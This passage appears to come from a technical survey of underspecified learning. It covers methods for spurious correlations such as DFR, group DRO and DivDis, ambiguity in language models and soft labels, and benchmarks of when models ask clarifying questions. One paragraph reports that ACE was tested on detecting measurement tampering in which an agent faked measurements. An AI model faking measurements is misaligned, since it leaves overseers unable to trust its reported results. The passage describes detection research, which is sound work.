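Balance also explains most of the apparent free improvement from retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, the 2023 experiments used part of the validation set for retraining, which is more balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they started from networks weakened by a poor method of balancing the classes, which left more room for improvement. When Hill and colleagues used held-out data with the original imbalance and did not balance the classes, retraining gave no clear improvement on any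 of the four datasets. They argue that AFR works because its weights effectively make the held-out data more balanced.

This makes last-layer retraining less surprising, but the method is still useful because a trainer needs to balance only a small held-out set and fitting one layer takes little computation. Hill and colleagues do not explain why ordinary training learns both features.

### Which labels each method needs

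The four methods that deal with groups directly differ in when they use group labels:

| Method | Group labels used in training | Group labels used to choose settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | all training examples | validation examples |
| JTT | none | validation examples |
| DFR | the balanced retraining set | validation examples |
| AFR | none | validation examples |

JTT and AFR use group labels for validation but not for training, though papers often describe them as working without group labels. Labeling only the validation set takes less work because it is much smaller than the training set, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem. Wang and colleagues also list XRM, which infers the groups without any group labels, even for validation. Such a method relies on the assumption that the patterns it finds in a network's mistakes correspond to the groups that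 matter.

### How the methods compare

Published rankings are hard to trust because the same method can score very differently from one paper to another. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes many of its comparison scores from earlier studies. It lists group DRO at 78.6 per cent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, whereas Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4. Park and colleagues' own method scored 91.2, which is 12.6 points above the first figure and 0.2 points below the second.

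Wang and colleagues combine invariance training with a new last layer. They report an average of 87.0 per cent across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9 for the next best method with the same access to group labels. However, they took the competing scores from papers with different experimental procedures, so the three-point lead is weak evidence that their method is better.

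Delzer and Bender compared five methods under the same conditions, starting each from the same biased network. They made the task deliberately hard. In most of their tests, a minority group had only eight training images and two validation images. Besides group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. The two most successful of these were:

- RR-ClArC, which finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to the spurious feature, and penalises the network for responding to it.
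- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which alters an image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, from four of the nine tests:

| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
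|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue slides; hospital's colour cast | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the best accuracy averaged over groups in six of the nine tests, but it also received the most guidance. Its teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a network that had already learned the intended rule from balanced data. The other methods had to learn that rule from a few exceptions to the spurious pattern. Bender also helped develop CFKD.

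DFR had to reuse training images because there were no others. In most tests, the network already classified all 32 of those images correctly, so retraining had almost no errors to learn from. DFR did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images from each group and the network still misclassified some of them. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to networks that were already biased, although it normally replaces ordinary training from the start. Their results are better evidence about correcting a network with very little data than about which method is best in general.

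The small validation sets also made it hard to choose good settings. Accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so a poor model can easily look perfect. Delzer and Bender found that the settings with the best validation scores were sometimes far from the best on test images. Earlier studies had usually chosen their settings with many more minority examples, which a hospital may not have if the disease is rare or its archive is small.

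### When the features always coincide

All the reweighting methods need at least a few exceptions. In the strict cow-and-camel data, two of the four groups are empty, so Group DRO has no loss to compute for them and DFR can't build a balanced set. JTT and AFR can still give more weight to pictures that the network gets wrong, but the ground indicates the correct animal in those pictures too. IRM has the same difficulty, because the ground is perfectly reliable in every reserve.

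Delzer and Bender point out that CFKD can still work in this case because it generates the missing combinations. For example, it might change the grass under a cow to sand and ask the teacher whether the picture still shows a cow. The teacher's answer supplies the information that the training data lack. Without a teacher, a learner can at best produce several rules that fit the data and leave the choice between them for later.

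## Can a model learn several interpretations and find out which one is meant?

In some cases, a network can learn several rules that all fit its training data, and a few labels from the setting where people will use it can then show which rule they want. The method needs unlabelled examples on which the rules disagree, and the intended rule may not be among those the network learns.

### Why an ordinary ensemble is not enough

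The obvious way to get several rules is to train an ensemble, a group of models that may differ only in their random seeds. Different seeds sometimes lead to different rules, but all the models have the same simplicity bias, so if one feature is much easier to learn than the others, most of the models will rely on it.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every land bird in the training set was pictured on land and every water bird on water. An ensemble of two ordinary models had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8 per cent. Using labels from the test setting to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0 per cent, because neither model had learned much about the birds. Their method, which trains two rules to differ, reached 82.4 per cent.

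### Training heads to differ

The method, called DivDis, trains one network with several heads. Each head is a separate last layer with its own predictions, and all the heads share the earlier layers. Besides the labelled training set, DivDis needs unlabelled examples from the target distribution, meaning the setting where the model will be used. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

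where fᵢ is head i and ŷᵢ is its prediction on a target example. The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled data, so every head has to fit the training labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data:

I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) = Σ p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) log [p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) / (p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ))]

The sum is over all combinations of the two predictions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one prediction reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent.

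The third term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix p(y), such as the one in the training set. Without it, a head could label every target picture "cow", which would make its predictions independent of every other head's even though it had learned no new feature. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled target photographs show all four combinations equally often. Three possible heads would label the target photographs like this:

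| Target photograph | Background head | Animal head | Reversed background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | camel | cow | cow |
| Camel on grass | cow | camel | camel |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | cow |

Two heads that both used the background would always agree, and their mutual information would be 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. The background head and the animal head agree half the time, and knowing one's prediction doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero.

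A penalty on agreement alone would favour the last column, which differs from the background head on every photograph. But the reversed head still uses only the background. Its predictions follow completely from the first head's, so their mutual information is 1 bit again, and DivDis penalises the pair as heavily as two identical heads. (The reversed head contradicts the training labels in the first and last rows. A flexible network could still learn it if the target photographs looked slightly different from the training ones, for instance because they came from another camera.)

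Independence doesn't fully determine what the heads learn. When the weather counts as a third feature, sixteen rules fit the training photographs, which makes 120 possible pairs. If all eight kinds of photograph are equally common in the target data, three of those pairs are independent. One is the animal rule and the background rule. Another combines a rule that follows the animal in sun and the background in shade with a rule that does the opposite. The penalty can't distinguish between these pairs, so DivDis relies on the network's simplicity bias to favour the first.

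### Asking for the right labels

The second stage chooses between the heads. For each target photograph, DivDis adds up the differences between the heads' predictions. A person labels the photographs with the largest totals, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Labeling a cow on grass wouldn't help because both heads predict "cow". They disagree about a cow on sand, so labeling that one photograph rules out the background head.

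In the worst case, a yes/no label rules out at most half of the remaining candidates, so telling k rules apart takes about log₂ k well-chosen labels. The sixteen rules take four labels, one for each combination missing from the training data, and each label halves the number of candidates. Two heads need only one label because the first stage has already discarded the other fourteen rules, possibly including the intended one.

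*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound for a related problem, where the candidates are different ways of matching a network's symbols to concepts. The minimum can be reached only if each label splits the candidates evenly. In the worst case, each label removes just one, so narrowing eight candidates to one could take seven labels.

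DivDis ranks photographs higher when they split the heads more evenly. A photograph that splits eight heads four against four has 16 disagreeing pairs, while one that splits them seven against one has 7. However, DivDis chooses all its photographs at once, so several may split the heads in the same way and add little new information.

Real heads also make mistakes, so one label can mislead. Lee and colleagues prove that if the labelled examples are drawn at random, the following number is enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

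m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. In the cow-and-camel case, the animal head is always right and the background head is right half the time, so Δ is 0.5. For a 95 per cent chance of success, 36 random labels are enough for two heads and 52 for sixteen. If Δ were only 0.1, two heads would need about 880. These are cautious guarantees. In an experiment with pictures that each joined a digit to a vehicle, one label chosen by disagreement was enough, and random labelling worked with 32.

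Trainers may not need any target labels if they can see which feature each head uses. In the same experiment, heatmaps for a single training picture showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

### How well it works

On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without exceptions, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways of using target labels. One added the labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other retrained the last layer on them, as in DFR. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis, because DivDis also learned from a large set of unlabelled target pictures that the other two methods did not use.

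DivDis was also tested on the standard Waterbirds data, in which some birds appear against the wrong background. When settings were chosen by average accuracy, without any background labels, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 81.0 per cent, over 18 points above JTT, the best of three earlier methods. When background labels were available for choosing settings, DivDis scored 85.6 per cent, about a point below JTT. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0 per cent either way, 14 points above JTT without group labels but 26 points below JTT with them.

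Making heads differ can also reduce worst-group accuracy. In one CelebA task, where the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, DivDis scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for ordinary training.

The results on medical images were mixed. DivDis identified tumours in tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. On the chest X-rays where drains indicate a collapsed lung, the AUROC for patients without drains rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. Even that gain relied on knowing about the drains, because the researchers had balanced the unlabelled set between patients with and without them.

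### Combining several models into one

Teney and colleagues also train several models that fit the same data, but they compare the features the models respond to instead of their predictions. A model's input gradient, ∇ₓf(x), shows how much its output would change if each pixel of picture x changed slightly. For each pair of models and each training picture, they add the penalty

cos²(∇ₓf₁(x), ∇ₓf₂(x))

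which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, so that the models respond to different changes in the picture.

This penalty on its own tended to produce models that each relied on one or a few pixels. Such models are technically different but may behave identically on real photographs, where single pixels rarely change alone. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that discourages sensitivity to changes not found in natural images. The method needs unlabelled images to learn which changes are natural, ideally including the kinds of images expected in use.

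They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: two kinds of digit, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the pictures was enough to predict the label. A model trained the ordinary way learned only the easier kind of digit. It scored about 100 per cent when that digit determined the label and about 50 per cent, which is chance, when another picture did, for an average of 62.5 per cent. Picking the best of the method's eight models for each picture gave an average of 76.2 per cent.

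They then combined the two models that did best on validation data from outside the training distribution. They kept the parts of the input that either model relied on, trained a new model on those parts alone, and repeated the process as long as accuracy improved. With some fine-tuning beforehand, average accuracy rose to 85.4 per cent, almost equal to the 85.5 per cent for models trained directly on each test task. Averaging the models' predictions did not work.

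These figures assume that someone can identify the best models. Like D'Amour and colleagues, Teney and colleagues argue that in-domain accuracy (their term for held-out accuracy) can't identify them without further assumptions. On the tumour slides, accuracy at the training hospitals was not correlated with accuracy at new ones, and the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. Teney and colleagues accept that in-domain accuracy may still be a useful rule of thumb, since real data has some regular structure. But accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labelled slides from the new hospital was a much more reliable guide, and correlated almost perfectly (0.9987) with accuracy on the full test set.

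### Where training for disagreement fails

For these methods to work well, the intended and spurious features have to disagree on the right share of the target examples. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains models to disagree on as many target examples as possible. DivDis worked best when the two features agreed on half of the target examples, and D-BAT worked best when they never agreed. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

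For example, if only 10 per cent of the target photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the animal and background heads agree on the other 90 per cent. Their mutual information is about 0.53 bits, so DivDis penalises the pair of rules that the trainers hope to find. Heads that disagree artificially on some of the ordinary photographs would have a lower penalty.

Diversity also doesn't guarantee that any of the rules is useful. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n target examples with yes/no labels, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all fit the training data, any two of which agree on at most half of the target examples, and none of which is more accurate than guessing. So the network's inductive bias has to favour sensible rules. In their experiments, switching from the best pretrained network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet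 did not reliably predict how well it would work.

Adding heads has had mixed results. On the four-picture collages, going from two heads to four raised DivDis's accuracy on the harder digit from 66.5 to 75.1 per cent, but its accuracy on the vehicles reached only 53.4 per cent, close to chance. In Benoit and colleagues' tests on bird and office-object pictures, three, four or five heads were not meaningfully better than two, and DivDis did worse with 64.

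Researchers also can't train networks directly on a count of disagreements, because the count doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so they use smooth substitutes. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that several common substitutes are not Bayes consistent, meaning that minimising them may not maximise the disagreement, even with unlimited data.

### Newer methods and larger models

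*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses target data on which the rules disagree too rarely. Its method, ACE, takes as input the minimum share of target examples on which the rules should differ. It finds the examples on which two heads are already most likely to disagree, up to that share, and trains the heads to disagree confidently on them. It leaves the other target examples alone, so the heads can agree on those.

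When the features conflicted in only 10 per cent of the target data, ACE with a minimum of 10 per cent beat both DivDis and D-BAT. But ACE's accuracy depends heavily on the minimum chosen. On standard Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 70.9 per cent with a minimum of 50 per cent and 53.9 per cent with a minimum of 10 per cent, compared with 67.7 per cent for DivDis. Daniels and colleagues can estimate a suitable minimum from unlabelled data, but they chose the cutoff for that estimate using information about the right answer. They also acknowledge that heads may still disagree over unrelated features.

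ACE was tested on detecting measurement tampering, using language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. In the labelled examples, good measurements always came with a good outcome, so a model could learn to detect either one. In about 10 per cent of the unlabelled examples, an agent had faked the measurements. ACE separated real from fake successes better than the simpler methods, but a method that looked for inconsistencies between several measurements did best.

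Large image classifiers are a harder case. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, found that DivDis hardly diversified models trained on ImageNet. On slightly corrupted pictures, five models gave an average of 1.04 different labels per picture. Their own method needs no target data, because it trains models to disagree on difficult training pictures. Averaging the predictions of five such models gave 48.7 per cent accuracy on a set of drawings and other renditions, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary ensemble. The best single model scored 45.3, compared with 44.9 for the best in the ordinary ensemble. The gain therefore came from averaging, and finding the right interpretation would have helped little.

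Other recent work uses disagreement for different purposes. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) searches for equally accurate variants of a pretrained network without retraining it. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clear images and disagree on blurred ones, so that disagreement can signal an unfamiliar input.

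For large language models, the closest successor adapts reward models to particular users or tasks. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attached 100 heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which increased its size by only 0.03 per cent. No penalty pushes the heads apart. Each has a fixed random component that helps to keep it different from the others. The method, HyRe, tests the heads on a few labelled examples and gives head k the weight

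wₖ = e^(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ e^(−Lⱼ)

where Lₖ is the number of examples it gets wrong. Each additional mistake cuts a head's weight by 63 per cent, but no head loses all its influence because of one bad label.

On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the original model scored 88.4 per cent and an equal-weight average of the heads scored 87.1. HyRe scored 86.5 with one labelled example from each test set, 88.5 with five and 89.7 with ten. The best possible weights would have given 93.1, so the heads differed in useful ways that HyRe only partly exploited with ten examples. A version with 8 billion parameters improved from 94.0 to 95.0 per cent with ten examples.

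HyRe did no better than equal weighting on four other datasets, which included online comments, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that the heads captured differences in people's preferences but not the behaviour needed in those new settings. Reweighting the heads does not change the model's predictions if they have all learned the same rule.

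## How do language models handle words, texts and prompts with more than one reading?

Language models can represent several readings of an input, but they usually answer as if it had only one. Much of language allows more than one right answer. "Bat" can mean an animal or a club, a half-finished sentence has many good endings, and a request to delete "the old file" could refer to any of three files. In the cow-and-camel examples, by contrast, every photograph had one right answer, and the difficulty was learning the rule behind it.

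### Words with more than one meaning

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) used invented words to measure how words with more than one reading affect training. They took two narrow collections of text, cooking recipes and simple children's stories, and replaced each chosen pair of words with a single invented word. Pairs with unrelated meanings became artificial homonyms, so "structure" and "marmalade" both became "structalade". Pairs with similar meanings became artificial general terms, so "mango" and "papaya" both became "papango".

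Each altered collection contained between 1 and 50 of these words. In half of the altered collections, the new words replaced every occurrence of the old ones. In the rest, they replaced only half of the occurrences, so "mango", "papaya" and "papango" all appeared, much as "fruit" and "mango" both appear in ordinary English. Regneri and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the 48 altered and 2 original collections, then measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word).

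Full replacement improved accuracy, and the improvement grew as the vocabulary shrank relative to the length of the text. Partial replacement made no significant difference overall. A model that must predict "papango" no longer has to choose between "mango" and "papaya", so the gain doesn't show that ambiguous words are easier to understand. The tokenizer also splits the invented words into several pieces, and the later pieces may be easy to guess from the first.

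Text containing the artificial homonyms was harder to predict than text without them, while text containing the general terms was easier, at least when those terms had fully replaced the originals. When the replacement was partial, models did worst on text containing the original words. Regneri and colleagues suggest that this could contribute to bias, for instance if a general term such as "president" made "chairwoman" harder to learn.

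They also examined whether the models separate the senses internally. "This is another structalade, like the other one" gives no clue to the sense, while "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade" does. For each of the two senses, they measured

shift = cos(x₁, y) − cos(x₀, y)

where x₁ and x₀ are the model's internal states for the sentences with and without the clue. The state y comes from the sentence without the clue, with "marmalade" in place of "structalade", and cos measures how closely two states point in the same direction.

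For homonyms, the clue shifted the representations in the middle layers towards the right sense. For general terms it barely shifted them, so "papango" stayed general even beside "mango". This may only be because the two fruits are already so alike that there is little room for a shift. Or the distinction may not help the models predict the next word, if the same words tend to follow either fruit.

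### Many plausible next words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can in principle represent all the ways a text might continue. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, argue that these probabilities are harder to learn when more continuations are plausible. They use "ambiguity" only to mean that a text has several plausible continuations. "The cat sat on the" counts as ambiguous because "mat", "floor" and "couch" could all follow, although its meaning is clear.

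The architectural argument concerns the model's last layer. Suppose a context has k equally likely next tokens, out of a vocabulary of d tokens.

1. The earlier layers turn the context into an embedding, a list of h numbers.
2. The last layer, a grid of h × d weights, turns the embedding into a score for each token, and the scores into probabilities.
3. To store a context, training adds a pattern to the grid that raises the scores of its k plausible tokens whenever that embedding appears.
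4. Embeddings of different contexts overlap slightly, so each stored pattern adds noise to the scores for other contexts. With n contexts stored, the variance of the noise is about nk/(hd). It grows with k because each pattern changes more scores.
5. The right tokens stand out only while the noise is small compared with the signal, whose size is fixed. The number of contexts the layer can store is therefore proportional to hd/k.

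A layer that could store a million contexts with one continuation each could store only about 100,000 with ten each. This calculation uses a simplified way of setting the weights, but Zucchet and colleagues prove that no other setting improves how capacity scales with the number of continuations per context by more than logarithmic factors.

The embedding also needs at least 2k numbers to represent every possible set of k equally likely tokens exactly, even if the earlier layers produce ideal embeddings. With 2,000 numbers, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

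Training is also harder when a context has k equally likely next tokens. Each token follows the context only once in every k occurrences on average, so the model's error at first falls k times more slowly. Late in training, a context with ten continuations still has about ten times the error of a context with one. Because the model is trained on one sampled token at a time rather than on the true probabilities, its scores keep fluctuating. This leaves an error proportional to (k − 1)/k, which is zero for a single continuation and already half its maximum for two.

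This helps to explain Regneri and colleagues' results. Merging "mango" and "papaya" into "papango" everywhere leaves fewer plausible next words. Merging them half of the time adds a third option, and the context can't show whether "mango" or "papango" comes next, because that depends only on where the researchers made the replacement. Prediction is harder in this case because more words could come next, which is separate from how many meanings each word has.

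Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text in which the previous two words determined the probabilities of the next, based on frequencies from the same children's stories. They measured ambiguity as the exponential of the entropy, which gives the effective number of continuations. That number is 2 for an even split between two words and about 1.4 for a 90/10 split. Among contexts it had seen equally often, a 4-million-parameter model made larger errors on those with more continuations. It tended to give some probability to words that never followed the context in the training text.

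Larger embeddings and training on the true probabilities instead of sampled words both helped mainly with the ambiguous contexts. Adding parameters or training for longer helped by about the same amount at every level of ambiguity. The predicted slow start didn't appear, perhaps because even the shortest training run continued past it.

The evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text. Zucchet and colleagues used the open 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 as a stand-in for the truth and found that the 1-billion-parameter version departed further from it in more ambiguous contexts. However, the larger model presumably makes errors too, and they may be worst in these same contexts. The pattern also had exceptions, as the two models agreed closely on some rare contexts where the next words could be copied from earlier in the text.

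Natural language has structure that the theory leaves out. Synonyms, for example, let a model handle many contexts with one shared mechanism instead of storing each separately. Zucchet and colleagues expect the problem to shrink in larger models but not disappear, and to matter most in small networks and in fine-tuning on data unlike the pretraining text.

### When people disagree about the label

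An item that people label can also have more than one right answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 judgements for each of 4,645 items from three language datasets. In two of the datasets, annotators read a context and decided whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They chose items from these two on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The majority label from the 100 judgements differed from the original majority label on 25 per cent of the items in one dataset and 32 per cent in the other.

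One context described a person gliding with a huge parachute. Fifty annotators judged it definitely correct that the person was "falling to safety", and the other fifty chose "neither". In another item, a woman sat on a bench wearing headphones. The original majority held that she was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". Adding annotators corrected this second label, but it would not give the parachute item a single right label. Carelessness probably does not explain the even split, because annotators had to pass tests on clear-cut items before and during the work.

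A majority vote gives a contested item the same kind of label as a unanimous one. The alternative is a soft label, which keeps the share p_c of annotators who chose each label c. Training then minimises

H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c

where q_c is the model's probability for label c. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so a 50/50 split teaches the model to give each label a probability of 0.5. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for the winner approaches 1.

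*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on sentence pairs, politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels reduced the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' by 13 per cent on the sentence pairs, 16 per cent on the politeness ratings and 32 per cent on the photographs. The paper gives 32 per cent as the average, but in its results table only the photographs reach that figure. Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two.

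A model can learn how annotators' labels are distributed without being given the share of annotators who chose each label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on one randomly drawn annotator's label per picture, with a new draw on each pass through the data. On average this gives the same loss as training on the shares themselves (soft labels), and it worked about equally well. The loss against the annotators' full spread of labels was 0.505 with random draws, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels. Accuracy on the most popular label differed by about one percentage point.

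Language-model pretraining works in much the same way, because each document supplies one writer's choice of next word. Drawing one label adds noise to each training step in proportion to 1 − Σp_c², which equals (k − 1)/k when k labels are equally popular. Zucchet and colleagues derived the same factor for next words.

Soft labels might help just by making a model less confident about everything. Label smoothing, which shifts a little probability from each training label to the others, does this without extra annotators. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that label smoothing could match the overall spread of human labels but could not identify which items people disagreed about, which took many annotators per item. On ambiguous images, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found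 that soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy beyond the gain from correcting wrong majority labels.

When asked, large language models can also estimate how much annotators will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict what share of annotators would, for example, call a post hateful or prefer one chatbot answer to another. They compared models trained on human feedback with reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. On items where people disagreed strongly, the reasoning models were closer to the human split in only 18 per cent of the matched comparisons. The reasoning models may have done worse because they were trained on problems with a single correct answer. Reasoning itself was probably not the cause, since asking the feedback-trained models to reason step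 by step usually improved their estimates.

### Prompts that fit two tasks

A prompt can contain examples from which the user expects the model to work out the task. These examples can fit more than one task, just as training data can fit more than one rule. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test of this problem. Each sentence in the test had two features, either of which could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, so the label X could stand for either one.

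In one experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences that were consistent with either of two tasks, then labelled a third. When the instruction named the relevant feature, people were almost always right. The best of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came close, while plain language models of similar size did poorly. When the instruction did not name the feature, both people and models mostly scored about 50 per cent. However, when the task was about whether the sentence contained "not", people got every answer right without being told the feature, which suggests that they have an inductive bias towards negation that the models lacked.

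Another experiment gave up to twenty labelled sentences and no instruction. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has a 50 per cent chance of ruling one task out, so after five sentences there is a 1 in 16 chance that both still fit. The best feedback-trained models found the right task more reliably than people did, though the participants may have tired. All of them fell well short of an ideal learner, and feedback training helped only the largest model and made a smaller one worse.

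Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data had happened to include ambiguous examples. To test this, they fine-tuned a plain model on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks, in which both features varied, and tested it on the other two, where it matched the feedback-trained model. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only the relevant feature varied brought no improvement. The first model had therefore learned to use examples to work out which feature mattered, even for features absent from its fine-tuning data, and had not just learned the format. Most of its prompts contained enough evidence to show which feature mattered, unlike fine-tuning data in which every example fits both a narrow lesson and a broad one.

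### Which reading do newer models choose?

Newer models still have strong preferences when examples in a prompt leave the task open. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gave a model two examples, in which [2, 5] gives 2 and [4, 3] gives 4. The rule could be "take the first number" or "take the even number". On new lists where the two rules gave different answers, the model never chose the even number. When one example was changed to [3, 4] gives 4, which fits only the even-number rule, it chose the even number 94 per cent of the time. The paper scored the first result as 0 per cent accuracy, but that result is better described as a preference, since both rules fit the original examples. The ambiguous prompt activated the model's components for taking the first number and weakened the signal for the even one.

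When the examples in a prompt don't identify the task, adding more of the same kind doesn't fix the problem. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared such prompts with prompts whose examples did identify the task. Models were more accurate with the identifying examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

Models also tend to settle on one reading of a sentence. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), models translated each ambiguous Chinese sentence 50 times. Base models, which have had only pretraining, more often produced translations that covered several readings. After instruction tuning, most models strongly favoured one reading. Later training may therefore help a model identify the user's intended task but make it less likely to show that a sentence has two meanings.

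Language models often favour the common or literal reading. Someone who says "if you're hungry, there's soup on the stove" normally means the soup is there whether or not you're hungry. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on "if" sentences in four languages, and the models rarely chose this kind of reading where people did. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the best model was less accurate on "they" referring to one specific person than on plural "they", while people found both easy.

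Some sentences don't give enough context to justify any single reading. In a test question from *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), one speaker promises a lot of backstory and another replies "Drop the lore man", which could mean "tell me" or "stop". Google's Gemini mentioned both readings but dismissed one. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) likewise reports that models given accounts of dates, friendships and workplaces rarely left the other person's intentions uncertain.

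### When do models ask?

A clarifying question can do the same work as a well-chosen label in the DivDis experiments, because one answer may rule out every reading but the right one. It's worth asking when

(chance of guessing wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > cost of asking

A 10 per cent chance of summarising the wrong article may not justify interrupting someone. The same chance of deleting the wrong database does.

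Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 era on 1,000 questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, including questions like "Who was the president?" with no year given. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Models asked less often when given relevant passages. Many models also flagged a large share of the clear questions, and the prompt for the answering task told them to answer, which makes the contrast between the two tasks less sharp.

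Later models with a tool for asking questions differ widely in how often they use it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 underspecified office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Anthropic found that in real use, its coding agent Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

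How often a model asks doesn't show whether it asks about the right things. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could recover a detail only by asking a specific question about it. These are the results for the database tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Solved with all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details recovered | Questions that were relevant |
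|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10 per cent when it had to ask for the missing details. The drop is steep partly because the test required a model to recover every detail to succeed. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of recovering each of four details would recover all four only 13 per cent of the time. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for relevant questions. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind not included in that training.

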